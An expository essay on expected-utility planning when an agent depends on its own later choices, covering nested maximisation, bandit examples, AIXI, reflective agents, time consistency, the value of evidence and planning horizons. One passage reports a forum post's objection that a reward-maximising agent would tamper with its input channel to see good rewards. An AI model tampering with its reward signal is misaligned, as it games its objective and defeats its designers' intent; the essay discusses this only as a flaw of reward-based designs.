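# Planning by expected utility when the agent must rely on its own later choices

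## What does the agent calculate when it scores an action?

An agent that plans by expected utility considers the ways the world might be and works out how well each available action would turn out in each of them. It then averages the results for each action, weighted by how likely each possibility is, and takes the action with the highest average. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists all use versions of this method. Textbook examples mostly involve a single decision, such as whether to buy insurance.

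Scoring an action is harder when other decisions will follow it, because the agent needs some idea of what it will do later. A chess player cannot value a move without some idea of the moves she will make afterwards, and a medical test is worth nothing if the doctor will ignore the result. The standard calculation assumes that at each later step, up to some last one, the agent will have learned from what it has seen so far and will take the best action available.

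### The parts of the calculation

At each time step, the agent takes one action and then receives one observation. The *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, for example "pulled the left lever, saw green, pulled it again, saw red". In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes the agent and the world as two computing machines that exchange messages on shared tapes. Each machine also has a private tape for its own working.

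An *environment* is a hypothesis about the world that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the action. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) requires only that an action have no effect on earlier observations. An environment's probabilities may therefore depend on something that happened a thousand steps ago.

The agent does not know which environment is the real one, so it starts with a *prior*, which assigns a weight to each possible environment before the agent has observed anything. After an observation, the agent *updates* the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation in the corresponding environment, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. For example, suppose two environments start with equal weight, and the observation had probability 0.9 in the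 first and 0.3 in the second. After updating, the first has weight 0.75 and the second 0.25.

The agent can average the predictions of all its environments, using their current weights, to get a single probability for each possible next observation. This average is usually written ξ (the Greek letter xi), and ξ(o | h, a) is the probability of observation o after history h and action a. Veness and colleagues prove that such a mixture of environments is itself an environment. The agent can therefore plan with ξ exactly as it would plan in one known environment, and the probabilities already reflect its uncertainty about which environment is real.

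A *utility function*, U, assigns a number to a whole history, with higher numbers for better histories. Much of the literature uses a special case in which every observation includes a reward and the utility is the sum of the rewards. A forum post, *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that such an agent cares only about its input, and would be willing to tamper with the input channel to see good things instead of making them happen. It proposes letting utility depend on the program that runs the world together with the agent's actions. This changes only the quantity at the end of each branch, so the structure of the planning calculation stays the same.

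A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. The *horizon* is the last step whose results count in the score. It is fixed if it stays at one date and moving if it always stays the same distance ahead, and the choice between the two has large consequences.

### From the last step backwards

*Nested maximisation*, which computer scientists also call expectimax, scores an action by alternating an average over observations with a maximum over the next action, down to the horizon. The agent considers every observation that might follow the action and, for each one, finds the best next action by scoring the options in the same way. At the last step, it uses the utility of the complete history.

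For a horizon m, write V(h) for the value of being at history h, Q(h, a) for the score of action a at that history, and hao for the history h with action a and observation o added at the end. Then:

V(h) = U(h), if h already includes step m

Q(h, a) = Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) · V(hao)

V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a), if steps remain

Here Σₒ is a sum over all possible observations and maxₐ is the largest value over all possible actions. Hutter uses the version with rewards, in which the value after step m is zero and each reward is added at the step where it arrives. Both versions rank actions the same way when utility is the sum of rewards.

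Substituting the lines into one another gives a single long expression for the score of an action aₖ at step k, where Σ[o] and max[a] mark what each sum and each maximum runs over:

Q(h, aₖ) = Σ[oₖ] max[aₖ₊₁] Σ[oₖ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘ] U(h aₖoₖ … aₘoₘ) · ξ(oₖ … oₘ | h, aₖ … aₘ)

The expression lists the steps in order of time, but the agent calculates it backwards, starting from the last step, m. No choices come after step m, so the score of an action there is a plain average of utilities. The agent works out its choice at step m for every history that could lead up to it, which gives each history a value. It can then score the actions at step m − 1 by averaging these values. The agent repeats this until it reaches the present, where each available action has a single score that accounts for every possible future.

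The agent carries out only the first action, and it chooses that action now, so the maximum over it needs no defence. The maxima nested further inside the expression cover choices the agent has not made yet. Each should be a forecast of the agent's own behaviour, but it always assumes that the later self will do whatever scores best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore state this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning*, where they define the value of an action by the payoff to an agent that takes it and "then acts optimally for remaining pulls".

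When the agent computes the inner maximum, it assumes that its later self will have updated, since the probabilities at each later step depend on the longer history it will have by then. It also assumes that its later self will maximise the same utility up to the same last step. Both assumptions hold if the agent keeps its goal, its horizon and its way of reasoning, but the calculation includes no check that it will.

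### Two arms

The simplest problem in which the agent's later choices matter is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. The agent has a fixed number of pulls to divide among several machines and does not know how well each machine pays.

The agent chooses between two arms. The safe arm pays 0.6 every time. The unknown arm either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. Utility is the total payment.

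With one step left, the safe arm scores 0.6 and the unknown arm scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe arm. The agent would learn what the unknown arm does by trying it, but would have no steps left to use that information.

With two steps left the agent first has to settle what it would do on the second pull after each possible first result.

| First pull | Payment | Probability | Best second pull | Total over both |
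|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown arm | 1 | 0.5 | Unknown arm, pays 1 | 2 |
| Unknown arm | 0 | 0.5 | Safe arm, pays 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe arm | 0.6 | 1 | Safe arm, pays 0.6 | 1.2 |

Starting with the unknown arm scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. Starting with the safe arm scores 1.2. The ranking has reversed, although the arms and the agent's beliefs about them have not changed.

The agent can reach the score of 1.3 only because it chooses its second pull after seeing the result of the first. If it had to fix both pulls in advance, pulling the unknown arm twice would be worth 1.0, pulling each arm once would be worth 1.1 in either order, and pulling the safe arm twice would be worth 1.2, so the best fixed sequence never includes the unknown arm. The formula accounts for the later choice by placing the second maximum inside the first average. Hutter makes the general point that the averages and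 maxima have to follow the order of time, or the calculation no longer captures how actions depend on earlier observations.

Trying the unknown arm first is worthwhile only if the agent's later self uses the observation. If the later self returned to the safe arm whatever happened, trying the unknown arm first would be worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If it stayed with the unknown arm whatever happened, the plan would be worth 1.0. Both values are below the 1.2 from choosing the safe arm twice, so an agent that expected either behaviour from itself should choose the safe arm from the start.

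The case for trying the unknown arm is stronger when more steps remain. With three steps left, the unknown arm scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.1. Pulling the safe arm first and then continuing optimally, by trying the unknown arm on the next step, scores 0.6 + 1.3 = 1.9. With ten steps left, the unknown arm scores 7.7, compared with 6 for pulling the safe arm every time.

In this example, a single pull reveals everything about the unknown arm. Kaelbling and colleagues treat the more usual case, in which an arm yields 1 with some unknown probability and the agent begins by treating every value of that probability as equally likely. After n pulls and w successes, the chance that the next pull yields 1 is (w + 1)/(n + 2). One success raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. If an arm of this kind replaces the unknown arm, the agent learns more slowly, so a trial needs more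 remaining steps to be worthwhile. With two steps left, trying the arm scores about 1.13, against 1.2 for the known arm. With three steps, the trial still scores slightly lower, at 1.78 against 1.8. With four, it scores higher, at 2.43 against 2.4.

The agent's utility in these examples counts only payments, with no bonus for exploring. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the best policy under this method still selects actions partly for the information they give, because the agent can use that information to gain further reward. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) expresses the same idea as an average over the ways in which imagined future data would change the agent's present beliefs. Because the agent updates on these imagined observations while planning, it can assign a value to a test before carrying it out.

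### AIXI

Nothing so far specifies which environments the agent should consider or how much weight each should get. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones.

Each environment is a program q that reads the agent's actions and prints observations. If the program is ℓ(q) bits long, its prior weight is 2 to the power of −ℓ(q). A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The programs use a code in which no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights never add up to more than one. The scheme goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s and is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

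AIXI applies nested maximisation to this prior. With rewards r as part of the observations, its action at step k is

argmax[aₖ] Σ[oₖ] max[aₖ₊₁] Σ[oₖ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum runs over all programs q that print o₁ … oₘ when they read a₁ … aₘ, and argmax means the action at which the maximum occurs. Bayes' rule seems to be missing, but it is present in the condition on q. A program that would have printed a different past drops out of the sum, and the remaining programs keep their weights. Rescaling these would multiply every score by the same number, so Hutter leaves that step out. Deterministic programs are enough to cover chance as well: Veness and colleagues give an equivalent formula in which the environments themselves are probabilistic.

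A good reason to take such a wide prior is that it limits AIXI's prediction errors in any computable world. If the real world is computable, the expected squared error of AIXI's predictions, summed over all steps, is at most ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that world. For a world with a shortest program of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 693 however long the interaction lasts, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The bound applies to predictions of what follows the actions the agent actually takes, and does not by itself show that those actions are good. Claims that AIXI is the best possible agent also need care. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight for simpler ones, and notes that AIXI is the upper bound on this measure by definition, which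 makes it optimal by the standard of its own prior.

No computer can run AIXI. Some programs in the sum print a few observations and then run forever without printing another, and no general procedure can tell these from programs that are merely slow. Adding up the weights of programs as they produce their output gives an estimate that rises towards the true sum, but we never know how far it still has to rise.

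Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, studied how close AIXI comes to being computable. They call a quantity limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if the program can never indicate that it has finished. With a finite horizon, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable. For the exact agent they could prove only a weaker bound, because when two actions look equally good, no finite amount of computation shows whether the gap between them is zero or just very small. They also note that for any one horizon m there are finitely many policies, so a finite table of AIXI's actions exists, but no program produces the right table for every m.

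Replacing the prior with a short list of simple environments removes this obstacle, but the tree of possible futures still multiplies at every step by the number of actions times the number of observations. With two of each, looking 10 steps ahead means about a million branches, and looking 20 steps ahead means about a trillion. Hutter considers an agent with something like a video camera, for which the number of combinations at a single step is around 2^65,536. He also constructs a bounded version, AIXItl, which is at least as good as any agent limited to programs of length l and computing time t, but its own computing time is of the order of t · 2^l. Veness and colleagues took a more practical approach, using a much smaller class of environments and sampling the tree instead of exploring all of it. Their search still updates the agent's beliefs within each sampled future, so the agent can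 choose an action for the information it would reveal.

### Why AIXI is not a reflective agent

A *reflective agent* represents itself, including its later reasoning, as part of what it reasons about. AIXI is not reflective in this sense, although it calculates its own later choices in great detail. Those choices enter the formula only as maxima. Because they are not events in any of the environments that AIXI considers, it has no probabilities for them and cannot learn about them.

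A program q takes the agent's actions as input and prints what follows. It may ignore the actions from step 10 onwards, so AIXI can come to believe that its actions will soon stop having any effect. But no program can express the hypothesis that AIXI will choose badly from step 10 onwards, because programs don't determine which actions AIXI takes. Whatever warnings the agent has observed, the formula still takes the maximum over its possible actions at step 10.

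Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. AIXI believes that it interacts with the world from outside and that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without considering that the game might be simulating him. Hutter's formal model makes the same separation by representing the agent and the world as two machines with private tapes.

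AIXI cannot easily be added to its own list of environments, because it is harder to compute than any environment on the list. Worlds that contain an exact copy of AIXI are therefore missing from the list, as are worlds that contain other agents of its kind. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) address this with agents that assign probabilities to whole universes and predict their own actions as part of them. What an agent learns about itself can then count as evidence about the rest of the world.

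Making such hypotheses precise raises a paradox, because a machine could request a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle resolves this. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of machines, including machines that consult it. When this machine queries whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, the oracle answers yes half the time and no half the time. The machine then prints each digit half the time, so neither answer is wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on an earlier proof that some reflective oracles are limit computable and extends it beyond the two-symbol case. A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter regard this approach as excellent and perhaps underrated,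 but they have a serious reservation. The agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat the chance to improve its own reasoning.

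## When is it right to assume that the later self will update and maximise?

Nested maximisation assumes that the later self will take the best action at every step. An agent could instead compare complete policies at the start by their average utility under the prior and bind itself to the best one. If choosing one action at a time always gives the same result as the best policy, the agent loses nothing by letting its later self choose.

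### Choosing a policy or choosing step by step

The two methods agree under four conditions:

- Constant utility: the later self ranks complete histories by the same function U.
- Updating: the later self's beliefs are the prior conditioned on the history.
- Memory: the later self knows the whole history.
- Actions only: the environment responds to the actions the agent has taken, and never to what it would have done after some other observation.

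The value of a policy π at the start is

W(π) = Σ[o₁ … oₘ] U(a₁o₁ … aₘoₘ) · ξ(o₁ … oₘ | a₁ … aₘ)

where each aₖ is the action that π gives for the history up to that point. We need to show that the highest W any policy can reach is the same number that nested maximisation gives as the value of the starting position.

Suppose there are two steps and the first observation is either green or red. The rules of probability split the sum into two parts:

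W(π) = ξ(green | a₁) · G + ξ(red | a₁) · R

G is the average utility after green, calculated with the prior conditioned on a₁ and green:

G = Σ[o₂] ξ(o₂ | a₁ green, a₂) · U(a₁ green a₂ o₂)

R has the same form, with red in place of green.

The policy's action after green affects only G, and its action after red affects only R. This step depends on the actions-only condition, because if the environment could respond to what the agent would have done after red, that action would also affect G.

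The agent can therefore find the best second action separately for G and for R. This relies on the agent remembering the colour, because an agent that had forgotten it would have to take the same action in both cases, and one action may not be best for both.

For a given first action a₁, then, the highest value of W is ξ(green | a₁) · max G + ξ(red | a₁) · max R. This is the score Q that nested maximisation gives to a₁, so the first action with the highest Q allows the highest W overall.

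The later self would choose what this policy prescribes. After green, it compares actions by their average utility. It uses the probabilities in G because of the updating condition, and the same U because utility is constant, so it maximises G. The original plan multiplied G by the probability of green, but that factor is the same for every second action, so it doesn't change which one is best.

With more than two steps, the agent applies this argument to the last step first. Each history just before the last step then has a single value, which leaves a problem one step shorter. The agent repeats the argument until it reaches the start. Histories with a prior probability of zero add nothing to the sum, so it doesn't matter what the policy does there.

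The example with two pulls has only six policies, so it can be checked by listing them all. The safe arm pays 0.6, and the unknown arm is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time. Two policies start with the safe arm, and they are worth 1.2 and 1.1. Four start with the unknown arm, and they are worth 1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.8. The worst of these leaves the unknown arm if it pays and stays with it if it doesn't. The highest value, 1.3, matches the score from nested maximisation.

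Economists and philosophers call this property *time consistency*, meaning that the plan an agent judges best now will still be the one it judges best when the time comes to carry it out. The formula can give the wrong answer when one of the conditions fails. For example, if the agent will not remember the result of its first pull, it should pull the safe arm twice, but an agent following nested maximisation would still start with the unknown arm. Forgetting can even lead an agent to reject the plan it had judged best, as with the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell which of two identical exits he has reached.

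The proof shows that the later self will carry out the best plan if it maximises, but we must assume separately that it will maximise. *Self-trust* is the agent's expectation that its later choices will be as good, by its present standards, as any it could impose now. The four conditions justify self-trust only if the agent also has good reason to expect that it will maximise.

### The value of free evidence

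If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, its present belief always equals the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it might have later. In the earlier example with two environments, one observation raised the weight of the first from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent expected to make that observation with probability 0.6, the average of 0.9 and 0.3. Without it, the weight would have fallen to 0.125. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the original weight.

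The agent therefore cannot expect evidence to push its beliefs in a particular direction, but it can still expect evidence to improve its decisions. In a 1967 paper, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision for the better.

Suppose the agent can choose among several actions now, or first do a free test with possible results e₁, e₂ and so on. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a after result e. The two options are worth:

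Choose now: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · EU(a | e)

Test, then choose: Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e)

As Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, the values of choosing with and without the test differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. After each result, the best action is at least as good as the one the agent would have chosen without the test, so the average over results is at least as high. The two values are equal only if the same action is best, or tied for best, after every result that might occur.

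If the agent chooses between the two arms only once and has no test, it chooses the safe arm and gets 0.6. A free test that reveals whether the unknown arm yields 1 lets the agent get 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, which raises the expected value of the decision to 0.8.

Less informative tests are worth less. If the test is equally likely to leave the agent 75% or 25% confident that the arm pays, the decision is worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.675. If the test would only move the agent's confidence to 55% or 45%, it is worth nothing, because the agent would choose the safe arm either way.

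Ramsey proved a result of this kind before Good did. His note *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey 1990), written in the 1920s, shows that free information raises expected utility. He plotted the value of the best decision against the probability of some fact. The plot bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. The gap between them is the value of a test that moves the agent to one of the two points. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

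The theorem depends on assumptions about both the test and the agent. One is that the test does not destroy what it tests. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello assures Abbott that he knows the match is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check.

Skyrms also notes that the agent must be certain it will update and then choose the best action. He imagines a prisoner who expects her captor to put a worm in her brain that will make her update on the opposite of what she observes, and a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly but then chooses the action with the lowest expected utility. Neither has reason to want the test. With the two arms, a compulsive loser would take the safe arm if the unknown arm pays and the unknown arm if it doesn't, for an average of 0.3, whereas choosing now is worth 0.6.

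Evidence can also spoil one of the agent's options. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. A plot summary would reveal the villain, and she would then prefer the biography, so she would rather choose without reading the summary. In some of his other cases, a predictor has filled boxes based on a prediction of whether the agent will look for evidence.

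The crime novel is a counterexample to Good's theorem but not to step-by-step planning. Good's proof assumes that learning a fact doesn't change the utility of each action in each state of the world. In nested maximisation, U applies to the whole history, including whether the agent read the summary. The four conditions can still hold, and a reader who used the calculation would correctly skip the summary.

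### Reflection

Good's proof assumes that the agent learns some fact for certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the proof to evidence that only makes something more or less likely, such as a glimpse of an object in poor light. Skyrms removed almost every assumption about how the learning happens. He assumed only that the agent accepts the change of belief as a genuine way to learn. This requires the agent to give a claim probability r now, on the supposition that it will give the claim probability r later.

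This is the Reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Write P₀ for the agent's present probabilities and P₁ for its later ones. Reflection requires, for every claim A and every number r:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

An agent that satisfies this condition treats its later self as an expert on every subject. If it knew that tomorrow it would be 80% confident of rain, it would be 80% confident of rain now.

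Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, collects six kinds. In one, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows that she will take it should not be 99% confident now that she can fly. In another, a diner is eating spaghetti but knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti at 10% of her dinners. Under Reflection, she should be 10% confident now that she is eating spaghetti.

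A less obvious case involves a traveller to Shangri La. A coin toss decides whether she goes by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, monks will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. The coin sends her by the mountains, and she knows this while she is travelling. When she arrives, her memories will be accurate, but she will no longer be able to trust them, so her confidence that she came by the mountains will fall to one half.

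Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts as fair and that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that she will take LSQ. She now gives herself a 1% chance of being able to fly, whether or not she takes it. A bookmaker can exploit her as follows:

- She sells a ticket for 1 cent that pays $1 if she can fly. They cancel the sale if she doesn't take the drug.
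- She bets 49 cents, at even odds, that she will take the drug.
- If she does take it, the bookmaker offers to sell the ticket back to her for 99 cents, and she agrees.

If she takes the drug, she loses 98 cents on the ticket and wins 49 cents on the bet. If she doesn't, she loses 49 cents on the bet. Either way, she ends up 49 cents worse off, although she considered each bet fair when she made it.

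### Incoherence and self-doubt

It would be strange if the certain loss showed that she ought to believe she can fly. Briggs explains this by distinguishing Dutch books that reveal incoherent beliefs from those that reveal only that the agent doubts her own coherence, which Briggs calls self-doubt.

The test is whether the bets would lose in every possible world, or only in the worlds where the agent has the beliefs that lead her to make them. Suppose the woman in the example never takes the drug. She has then made only two bets, which would have won her 50 cents if she had taken the drug, been unable to fly and refused to buy back the ticket. So the bets themselves do not guarantee a loss. The only reason she can't profit from them is that the drug would have changed her beliefs and led her to buy the ticket back.

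An agent that breaks Bayes' rule when it updates is incoherent by this test, as long as it cannot be mistaken about what it has observed. An agent that only suspects it will break the rule is self-doubting. Briggs argues that self-doubt need not be a fault. For example, someone with good evidence that she will take LSQ should expect her later beliefs to be unreliable.

Briggs keeps a qualified version of Reflection. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability, given some idealising assumptions, if the agent is certain that it will update correctly and that what it learns will be true. This requirement rules out most of the counterexamples, because someone who expects to take the drug or forget her dinner lacks that certainty.

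Briggs also gives a correction for agents that expect some error:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is how much the agent expects a later belief of r to exceed, on average, the belief it would have reached by updating correctly on true evidence. Suppose Persi, a magician, is about to report the result of a fair coin toss. You are 90% sure that he knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, because half of his guesses are right. Your later belief will be 1, so D is 0.05, and your present belief in heads, supposing that Persi will convince you of it, should be 0.95.

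The correction only rearranges the rules of probability, so the agent needs evidence about its own reliability to estimate how large D is. But unlike nested maximisation, the correction gives self-doubt a definite place in the calculation.

### Trusting a later self that is unsure

An agent's later beliefs can be useful without being exactly right. Suppose the agent can do a free test on the unknown arm but may have trouble interpreting the result. After the test, the agent will be 90% confident that the arm pays if it does, and 20% confident if it doesn't.

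The agent's average later belief is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, which is higher than its present belief of 0.5. Reflection also fails. The agent will be 90% confident only if the arm pays, so if it supposes that it will be 90% confident, it should now be certain that the arm pays. Yet the test is as good as a perfect one for choosing between these two arms, because the agent's later self will choose the unknown arm exactly when it pays, and the decision is worth 0.8.

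Now suppose that the test will leave the agent 20% confident that the arm pays if it does, and 80% confident if it doesn't. The average later belief is 0.5, the same as the agent's present belief, but the later self will choose the wrong arm every time, so the decision is worth only 0.3. An average later belief equal to the present one is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good later decisions.

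*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses two sets of probabilities with this structure to compare principles of deference. In both, the expert is *modest*, which means that it is not certain what its own probabilities are. The later self in the first example must be modest, because if it could tell that its confidence was exactly 90%, it could work out that the arm pays.

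Dorst, in *Evidence*, had earlier proposed a principle called Trust for cases of this kind. Its simplest form replaces the exact value in Reflection with a lower limit:

P₀(A | P₁(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

If the agent supposes that it will later be at least 70% confident of something, it should now be at least 70% confident of it. The full principle applies the same rule to beliefs conditional on any further information.

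Dorst uses a lower limit because an exact figure can count against a claim. If an expert's probability might be 50% or 100%, learning that it is 50% rules out 100%. But as long as the expert's probabilities tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones, learning that the probability is *at least* some number can never count against the claim. The useful test above satisfies Trust. The misleading one violates it, because if the agent supposes that the test will leave it at least 80% confident that the arm pays, it should now be certain that the arm doesn't pay.

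Dorst also linked Trust to the value of free evidence. An agent must satisfy Trust if, for every decision, it expects to do at least as well by following the evidence as by choosing now. He proved the converse for experts that all start from one prior and condition it on what they learn, even if they are unsure exactly what they have learned. The later self in nested maximisation starts from the agent's own prior, so Trust is the weaker condition that such an agent needs if it may be unsure what it has learned.

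Dorst conjectured that the two were equivalent in general, but he and his colleagues later found a counterexample. In it, a bet yields 29, −3 or −13 in three possible worlds. The agent gives these worlds probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so it expects to lose 0.26 by accepting. The expert would accept the bet in every world. The agent satisfies Trust, yet expects to do worse by letting the expert decide than by declining.

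The solution was to apply the same rule to estimates of any quantity, not just to the probabilities of claims. If the agent supposes that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least t, the agent's own estimate should also be at least t. Dorst and colleagues call this Total Trust and prove that it holds exactly when the agent would be willing to let the expert make any decision on its behalf. Total Trust is more relevant to planning than agreement about probabilities is, because the later self will be making decisions for the agent.

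### How reliable must the later self be?

Willingness to leave every decision to the later self is a demanding standard. An agent facing one problem only needs to know whether its later self is reliable enough for that problem.

Some philosophers doubt that an agent should predict its own free choices. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, describes a friend who has come into money and says that he will probably gamble it away, as if he had no say in the matter. White accepts an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that the probability of choosing an option has no place in deciding whether to choose it, but he points out that this covers only the choice the agent is making now. A person may still decide not to phone her mother because she expects to say something cruel during the call. In the same way, an agent choosing its first pull can use a prediction of its second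 pull, but not of its first.

Suppose that on the second pull the later self chooses the better arm, according to its evidence, with probability q, and the worse arm otherwise. If the agent tries the unknown arm first, the first pull is worth 0.5 on average. The later self will then know what both arms pay. If it chooses the better one, the second pull is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it chooses the worse one, the second pull is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. The total is

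0.5 + 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.8 + 0.5q

If the agent pulls the safe arm first, its later self learns nothing about the unknown arm. The better arm for the second pull is then the safe one, worth 0.6, and the worse is the unknown one, worth 0.5 on average. The total is

0.6 + 0.6q + 0.5(1 − q) = 1.1 + 0.1q

| Reliability q | Unknown arm first | Safe arm first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
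| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.175 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.75. Its value depends more on q than the safe arm's does, because a wrong second choice lowers the payoff by 0.4 or 0.6 after the unknown arm but by only 0.1 on average after the safe arm.

Nested maximisation always uses the values for q = 1, so it selects the unknown arm even when the later self is unreliable. The loss is small if q is just below the threshold. At q = 0.6, for example, the agent gets 1.1 on average when it could have had 1.16. The loss grows to 0.3 at q = 0.

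A single value of q is a simplification, since people and machines tend to make fewer mistakes when the difference between the options is large. Let q₁ be the later self's reliability after trying the unknown arm and q₂ its reliability after pulling the safe arm. Trying the unknown arm is worthwhile if q₁ is greater than 0.6 + 0.2q₂. If the later self chooses at random when the options are close, so that q₂ = 0.5, q₁ need only exceed 0.7. If the agent can bind itself to the safe arm for both pulls, q₂ is in effect 1, and q₁ must exceed 0.8.

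Reliability also matters when gathering evidence doesn't reduce utility. Suppose the agent can test the unknown arm before a single choice. Testing the arm and leaving the choice to its later self has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.5q. Choosing the safe arm now has an expected utility of 0.6, so the agent should refuse the test if q is below 0.6.

More steps make a trial easier to justify. Suppose the agent has ten pulls and could bind itself to the safe arm for all of them. Compared with doing that, trying the unknown arm loses 0.1 on the first pull and gains 0.5q − 0.3 on average on each of the other nine, so the trial is worthwhile when q is above about 0.62. Even with unlimited pulls, q would have to exceed 0.6, because below that each later pull is worth less on average than the safe arm.

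## What goes wrong when the agent looks only a set number of steps ahead?

Nested maximisation works backwards from a last step, and nothing after that step affects the score. An agent with a horizon fixed at step 10 will therefore accept a loss of 1,000 at step 11 in exchange for a gain of 0.01 at step 10.

An agent can be badly short-sighted and still be time consistent. This one will not regret the trade at any step up to the tenth. Its utility function stays the same throughout, so the four conditions for step-by-step planning can all hold, and the agent carries out the plan it made at the start. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason.

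One remedy is to have the agent plan to the end of its working life. Hutter agrees that this is the right choice when the length of that life is known, but says it is usually unknown, because how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it performs. Setting the last step very far in the future makes the problem less pressing, but removing it altogether causes other difficulties.

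### A horizon that moves

Another way to avoid choosing a date is to use a moving horizon, but this can be much worse than a fixed one.

Suppose the agent owns a fund that it can cash once, at any step. The fund pays t if the agent cashes it at step t, and nothing before then. If the horizon is fixed at step 10, the agent waits until step 10 and gets 10.

Now suppose the horizon always lies two steps ahead.

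| Present step | Last step that counts | Value of cashing now | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Cash at step 3 for 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Cash at step 4 for 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Cash at step 5 for 5 |
| 100 | 102 | 100 | Cash at step 102 for 102 |

At every step the agent intends to cash the fund two steps later, so it never cashes it and gets nothing.

The agent goes wrong in the inner maxima, where it assumes that its later self will look no further than the present horizon. At step 1, it works out what it will do at step 3 by maximising utility up to step 3. That calculation ignores later steps, so the agent concludes that it is certain to cash the fund. But when it reaches step 3, it maximises utility up to step 5, and it waits. Of the four conditions, constant utility fails, because the agent ranks histories by one function at step 1 and by another at step 3. *Sequential Extensions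 of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent fails to anticipate its own actions.

An agent that looks a thousand steps ahead would also wait forever. The problem arises even when the reward is bounded. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can collect a single reward of (k − 1)/k at step k. The reward never reaches 1, so waiting soon gains almost nothing, but an agent that counts only the present step and the next one still puts off collecting it at every step. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses nearly the same example and calls the result the worst behaviour that time inconsistency can produce.

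Chess programs nevertheless routinely use moving horizons. They search a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in such programs, presumably because few games reward delay the way the fund does.

Hutter describes a class of problems in which a moving horizon does no harm. The agent's tasks come in separate episodes, such as chess games of limited length, and nothing the agent does in one episode affects the next. If the horizon is at least as long as an episode, the agent sees every result that its present choice can influence, and any additional steps it sees belong to later episodes, which the choice cannot affect. With a shorter horizon, the agent may miss some of those results. An agent that looked only one move ahead would play very bad chess, even if it received rewards for capturing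 pieces as well as for winning.

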